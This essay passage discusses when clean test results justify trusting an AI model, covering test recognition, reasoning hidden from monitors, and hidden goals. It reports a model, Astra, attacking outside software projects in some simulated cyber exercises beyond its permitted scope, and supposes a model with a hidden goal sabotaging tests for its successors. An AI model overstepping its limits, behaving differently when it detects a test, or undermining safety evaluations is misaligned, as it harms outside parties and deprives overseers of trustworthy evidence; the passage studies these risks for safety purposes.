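Low susceptibility is a sensible basis for trusting a model when susceptibility tests can find its likely faults. If a model can't recognise a test, or can't plan anything complicated without writing it down where a monitor will see it, then good behaviour in tests is decent evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The main danger is then that an outsider hijacks the model, or that it goes beyond what it was allowed to do in order to finish a task.

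Simple measures can often reduce faults of that kind. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could attack outside software projects. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute cautions that Astra often suspected the environment was simulated, so the rates in real use could differ. But the drop from 12 percent to 0.4 percent suggests that an unclear boundary caused much of the problem.

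Even for such a model, the agency would have to meet some further conditions. It would need to:

- limit access so that the worst plausible loss is small compared with the benefit, and preferably reversible
- use tests that resemble the real work and that the developer has not trained on
- repeat the assessment whenever the model, its tools or its instructions change
- have somebody other than another copy of the same model check its work

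Low vulnerability cannot stand in for knowing a model's intentions when the model can recognise tests and act without visible reasoning, and its job would let it do serious damage before anyone noticed. Clean test results may then provide almost no evidence about whether it has hidden goals, and nobody can rely instead on a known low rate of hidden goals among such models. Making the model harder to hijack would still be worthwhile, but it would not reduce the risk from the model's own goals.

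Low vulnerability fails most clearly as a substitute for knowing an AI's intentions when the AI's work includes overseeing other AIs. Carlsmith is especially worried about models that quietly undermine efforts to align and secure later ones. The UK AI Security Institute found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research in its tests, which is encouraging, though it tested only a narrow range of behaviour. If a model with a hidden goal wrote the tests for its successor, it could lower *s* for every later model, and the successor's clean results would be even weaker evidence than its own.
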